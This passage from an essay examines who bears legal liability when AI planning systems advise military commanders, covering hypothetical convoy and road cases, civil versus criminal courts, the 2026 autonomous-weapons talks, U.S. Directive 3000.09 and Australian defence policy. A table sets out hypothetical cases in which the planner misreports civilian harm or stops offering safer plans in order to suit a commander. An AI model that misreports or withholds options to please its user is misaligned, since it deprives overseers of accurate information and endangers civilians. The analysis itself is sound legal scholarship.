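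In one hypothetical case, a pilot attacks a convoy because sensor drones have classified it as a military target, but the vehicles are carrying refugees. It matters a great deal to the pilot's liability whether the drones sent live video, which the pilot ignored, or only a label that the pilot had no way to check, even though the pilot's title is the same in both versions.

The proposal works well on some variations of the road case:

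| What passed between commander and planner | Where liability would tend to fall |
|---|---|
| The commander asks about civilian harm and the planner wrongly reports none | The builder, and the officials who approved the planner |
| The planner reports a crowd on the road and the commander ignores it | The commander, who was at least aware of the risk |
| The commander keeps rejecting slow plans, so the planner stops offering the safer ones | Both the commander and those who let the planner adapt in this way |

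The proposal helps in the last variation, where the commander never saw a safe plan to reject and the planner was only adapting to the commander's choices. A court that examined only one of them would misunderstand how the dangerous plan prevailed. The court would need a record of the whole exchange, so the proposal depends on the army keeping good logs.

The original case involved little interaction. The planner displayed a plan and a number, and the commander approved the plan. The most important mistakes came earlier, in the design and approval of the planner itself. A rule based only on the exchange in the headquarters would miss those mistakes and focus on the commander. It would also give an army a reason to keep such exchanges short, so that the planner had fewer chances to give wrong answers about civilians.

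The interaction also suits civil law better than criminal law. Walker-Munro and Assaad distinguish civil liability, which usually leads to compensation, from criminal liability, which usually leads to prison. A civil court can divide compensation between a careless commander and a careless builder according to what each contributed, but a criminal court cannot divide guilt for a war crime in this way. It can use the logs as evidence of what the commander knew, but it can convict the commander only if every element of the offence is proved.

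### Which rules reach decision support in December 2026

The most prominent international talks, on autonomous weapons, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press). Russia's procedural objections had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week, according to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026).

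The members agreed that a group of government experts will spend two years drawing up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). Even a binding treaty on these weapons would probably not cover the planner, or any other system whose advice a person must approve.

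American policy has a similar limit. The U.S. Department of War's Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. But the directive covers only weapon systems, so a planning system that just gives advice appears to fall outside it.

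In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No revised text appears to be public. The main dispute is over the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would probably bring Maven under the directive. It might also cover the planner, which picks out a district's electricity supply, if selecting a target includes recommending one. The directive would then require more testing and review, but it would not give victims a right to compensation.

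The Pentagon's targeting doctrine covers decision support. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

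Australia's Defence AI policy, from March 2026, is broader than the American directive because it applies to AI use across defence, which should include planning software. It requires AI to be lawful, follow values-based principles and have controls proportionate to the risk. The Cove complains that neither the policy nor published Australian doctrine turns these requirements into a standard for an officer deciding whether to accept a machine's recommendation. Australian commanders may in practice follow whatever standard an ally has built into the software. Australia also did not join the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

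Article 57 already imposes legal duties on Australian commanders. The article in The Cove also relies on command responsibility under Additional Protocol I, but that doctrine has the same weakness as Article 28, because it concerns breaches by subordinates. A written order would be more useful. It could forbid commanders to approve any machine-generated plan unless someone on the staff has checked and signed an estimate of civilian harm. A commander who ignored the order could be charged with disobeying it, and the prosecutor would not have to prove what the planner was doing or why.
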